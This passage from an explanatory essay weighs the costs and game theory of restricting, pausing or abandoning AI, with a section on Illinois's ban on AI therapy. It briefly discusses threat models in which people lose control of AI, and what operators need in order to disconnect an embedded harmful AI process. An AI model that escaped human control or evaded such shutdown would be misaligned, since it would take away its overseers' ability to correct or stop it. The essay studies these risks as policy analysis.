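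The result depends on several assumptions. If risk rises more than proportionally with the speed of development, a rush to catch up after the pause could cancel the benefit. A freeze that also stops chip production, as Krueger proposes, would leave fewer unused chips for such a rush. But a freeze also preserves the dangers of existing models along with their functions, a drawback that the paper identifies and supporters of a freeze seldom mention. If those models are already too dangerous, only restricting or withdrawing them can help.

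### Paying more than a rival

A company or country that could give work back to people may still lose by doing so alone. Suppose two translation agencies share a market of 1,000 contracts a year. Each contract costs $1,000 to translate by hand, or $220 if a translator checks an AI translation. If both agencies use people and charge $1,200, each translates 500 contracts and makes a profit of $100,000. If one switches to AI and charges $1,100, it wins every customer and makes $880,000. If both use AI, competition pushes the price down to, say, $420, and each makes $100,000 again.

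| | B uses people | B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses people** | A $100,000, B $100,000 | A $0, B $880,000 |
| **A uses AI** | A $880,000, B $0 | A $100,000, B $100,000 |

Neither agency can afford to use people while the other uses AI, but both would earn just as much if a law made them both go back to using people. Their customers would pay $780 more for each contract, or $780,000 a year if they still bought all 1,000. Competition within one country is therefore a good reason to regulate every firm at once, though it does little to show that a restriction is impossible. The law would also have to cover imported translations, or customers would buy from an agency abroad.

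No government can pass a law that binds a rival state, so a joint moratorium on AI would depend on voluntary compliance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the same abilities that make AI hazardous, such as hacking. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and, with no way to check, would continue too. The paper instead proposes deterring reckless projects by threatening to sabotage them.

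In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find that a moratorium can be in states' interest even if states are selfish. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and, in the harshest version, 0 if its rival wins safely. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C, so C = 1 means a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none.

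Two equal states that make the same choice each have an even chance of winning. If the outcome depends mostly on capability rather than luck, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 per cent of the time, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The same method gives the other entries in the table.

| | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
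| A state races while its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Both states race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
| A state pauses while its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 0.28 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 4, a state does better by pausing if it expects its rival to pause (0.50 against 0.20), and by racing if it expects its rival to race, so diplomacy could change the outcome. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. For equal states, the boundaries between these three cases are at C values of about 1.6 and 8.9.

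A large lead changes the result. If the stronger state would win 88 per cent of equal contests and C is 3, it prefers to pause, while the weaker state races because that is its only real hope of winning. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more countries. But if losing the race were less disastrous, states would agree to pause at a lower C.

In the model, a state that "pauses" keeps working with maximum safety and can still win, which is why two pausing states get 0.50 each. If pausing meant building nothing, and both states still valued the resulting stalemate at 0.50, an agreement to pause would hold once C passed 2.3. But if its rival were racing, a state would get −0.15C by stopping and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing, so it would always race, however bad the catastrophe. That result depends on the model's assumption that the risk is 15 per cent whether one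 state races or two, and a second racer might increase it. Still, selfish states seem much more likely to stop together than one after the other.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favours trying to slow down if other countries do, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a release from Senator Sanders's office. Such promises commit them to nothing until someone else acts. The best Chinese models are now only months behind American ones, which weakens PauseAI's argument that the United States could pause first because China is far behind.

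Two of the seven people who wrote the moratorium paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The paper gives no estimate of C for any actual government, and it concedes that competition dominates today. Its evidence that governments are becoming more worried is mostly open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, none of which shows what a president would choose in a crisis.

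Competition between countries affects restricting, pausing and abandoning AI differently. A country that restricts AI by reserving therapy or translation for people pays more for those services but gives its rivals no military advantage. A country that pauses AI development risks losing future advantages. One that abandons AI would also lose the systems its armed forces already use.

### When the right to stop is not enough

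Hendrycks and colleagues expect military dependence on AI, along with several other kinds, to grow until stopping is no longer practical. In their account, AI begins by writing emails and doing office work, then runs projects and departments, and finally manages supply chains too complicated for anyone to follow. Companies that refuse to use it fall behind, people lose the skills to take over, and switching AI off becomes like switching off the power grid. They hand over control without ever deciding to, because each step only saves some time or money.

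*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes what it takes to stop an AI system that has become part of daily operations. Operators must be able to find the harmful process, see what it is doing and disconnect it from everything else. Somebody must have the authority to order this, but that authority is of little use unless essential services can continue by other means. A spare copy of the AI system can keep a service running, but operators may then have to shut down that copy too, and it doesn't help if it fails for the same reason as the original.

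Neither work measures how far this has gone. The closest thing to a test is the American government's ban on Claude, but most agencies switched to another AI system, so the ban doesn't show how much they depend on AI itself.

*We need a hardware moratorium now* makes the common argument that stopping becomes more expensive the longer governments wait, which is very plausible for a withdrawal. In the worked example of the cost index, giving up AI raised costs by 4.4 per cent when AI accounted for 1 per cent of spending, and would raise them by 23 per cent if AI accounted for 5 per cent.

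The argument is weaker for a freeze, because a later freeze keeps more functions than an earlier one. But delay increases the money and political power behind the next model, and perhaps the danger of the last model released before the freeze. Reliance would also keep deepening during a freeze. Companies would keep finding uses for existing models for years, and in the "enrichment paradox" model people lose their skills even though AI's capability stays the same. A government that froze AI in 2027 to keep the option of withdrawing it in 2037 would have to preserve people's skills in the meantime.

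Peter Barnett rates the political influence of AI companies as a reversible obstacle, losing the ability to track new chips as difficult to reverse, and releasing AI models that can operate by themselves as almost impossible to reverse. Recent American politics supports the first rating. Krueger reports that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures about data centres in November 2026, and takes this as a sign that they want to pause AI itself, though some may only have wanted lower electricity bills. A few weeks later, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that Amodei had proposed a law to slow the development of advanced AI, and that safety experts thought it would still allow dangerous progress.

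### What people would pay to stop AI

Voters might reasonably want to stop AI even if it would make their country richer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that can block AI development by permanently giving up part of its consumption. If development continues, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of a sudden leap in AI that raises the economy's output by half. The household might gain or lose from the leap, since the owners of AI companies could take most of the proceeds, and it cannot protect itself by buying shares in companies that are still private or don't exist yet.

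In Chen's example, the household starts with 70 per cent of all consumption. A leap has a 70 per cent chance of raising its consumption to 2.1 times the original level and a 30 per cent chance of cutting it by a quarter. On average, the household would gain a lot. But it is very cautious, with a risk aversion of 10 on the scale economists use, and would rather give up 1 per cent of its consumption permanently than take the chance.

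Chen explains in the preface that AI agents wrote nearly all of the rest of the paper, and that the general result about blocking AI is wrong as stated because it holds only when there is no risk of extinction. The example includes a 5 per cent chance that a leap ends in extinction. Its conclusion still holds without that chance, and the household would then pay up to about 1.2 per cent of its consumption to stop AI.

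The result depends on how cautious the household is and on the cost of blocking AI. With a risk aversion of 4, the figure Chen uses for share prices in the same paper, the household would pay nothing to block AI, because the likely gain outweighs the possible loss. The 1 per cent cost of blocking AI is an assumption. If giving AI up raised costs by 4.4 per cent, even the cautious household would let development go ahead.

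Sharing the gains could also persuade the household to accept AI. Chen considers a much larger leap, in which output grows tenfold but the household's consumption would halve. A 30 per cent tax on AI owners would instead leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if the government wasted 27 per cent of the revenue. People who oppose AI because they expect to lose their income might therefore accept it in return for a credible promise of compensation, but that promise would not address the objection of people who expect AI to kill them.

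### Reserving therapy for people in Illinois

Restrictions on particular uses of AI already exist. In August 2025 the US state of Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves psychotherapy for licensed people. Companies may not offer AI therapy to the public, and therapists may not let AI talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own. Therapists can still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, billing and notes. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

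Therapists did this work long before chatbots, and most of them still do it, so Illinois did not have to revive a lost profession. But the state still faces a shortage of therapists. In 2024 the US Health Resources and Services Administration counted about 122 million Americans, more than a third of the population, in areas without enough mental health professionals. In a 2023 survey by the American Psychological Association, 56 per cent of psychologists had no room for new patients.

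Many people who use AI for mental health advice may therefore have no therapist to go to. McBain and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 5.4 million Americans aged 12 to 21 had done so, about two-thirds of them at least once a month. If each of those 3.5 million regular users saw a therapist for one hour a month instead, and each therapist could see clients for 100 hours a month, the country would need 35,000 therapists to see them. Illinois, with 3.7 per cent of the population, would need about 1,300.

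The law itself probably creates a smaller gap than that. It applies to products that offer therapy, so a general chatbot that makes no such claim can presumably still answer a teenager who feels miserable. That limits the damage but also weakens the protection, because the teenager may get bad advice from a system that nobody designed to give it.

How much patients lose from a ban depends on how good the banned products are. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 per cent among the depressed participants who used it, a much larger improvement than among those on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations for safety, which a commercial app might not do. They also didn't compare the chatbot with a human therapist, so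 the trial can't show that it is as good as one. But a waiting list is the relevant comparison for someone who would otherwise be on one.

Illinois made the shortage of therapists easier to manage by letting them keep AI for paperwork. If software halves the time a therapist spends on notes, one who spends 25 hours a week with clients and 10 on notes can see clients for another five hours, or 20 per cent more. Withdrawing all AI would take those hours away.

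Hiring 1,300 more therapists at $100,000 a year would cost $130 million a year, or about $10 per resident of Illinois. The state could afford that. But a new counsellor typically needs a master's degree and about two years of supervised work, so people who started training when the law took effect would not be fully qualified until around 2030.
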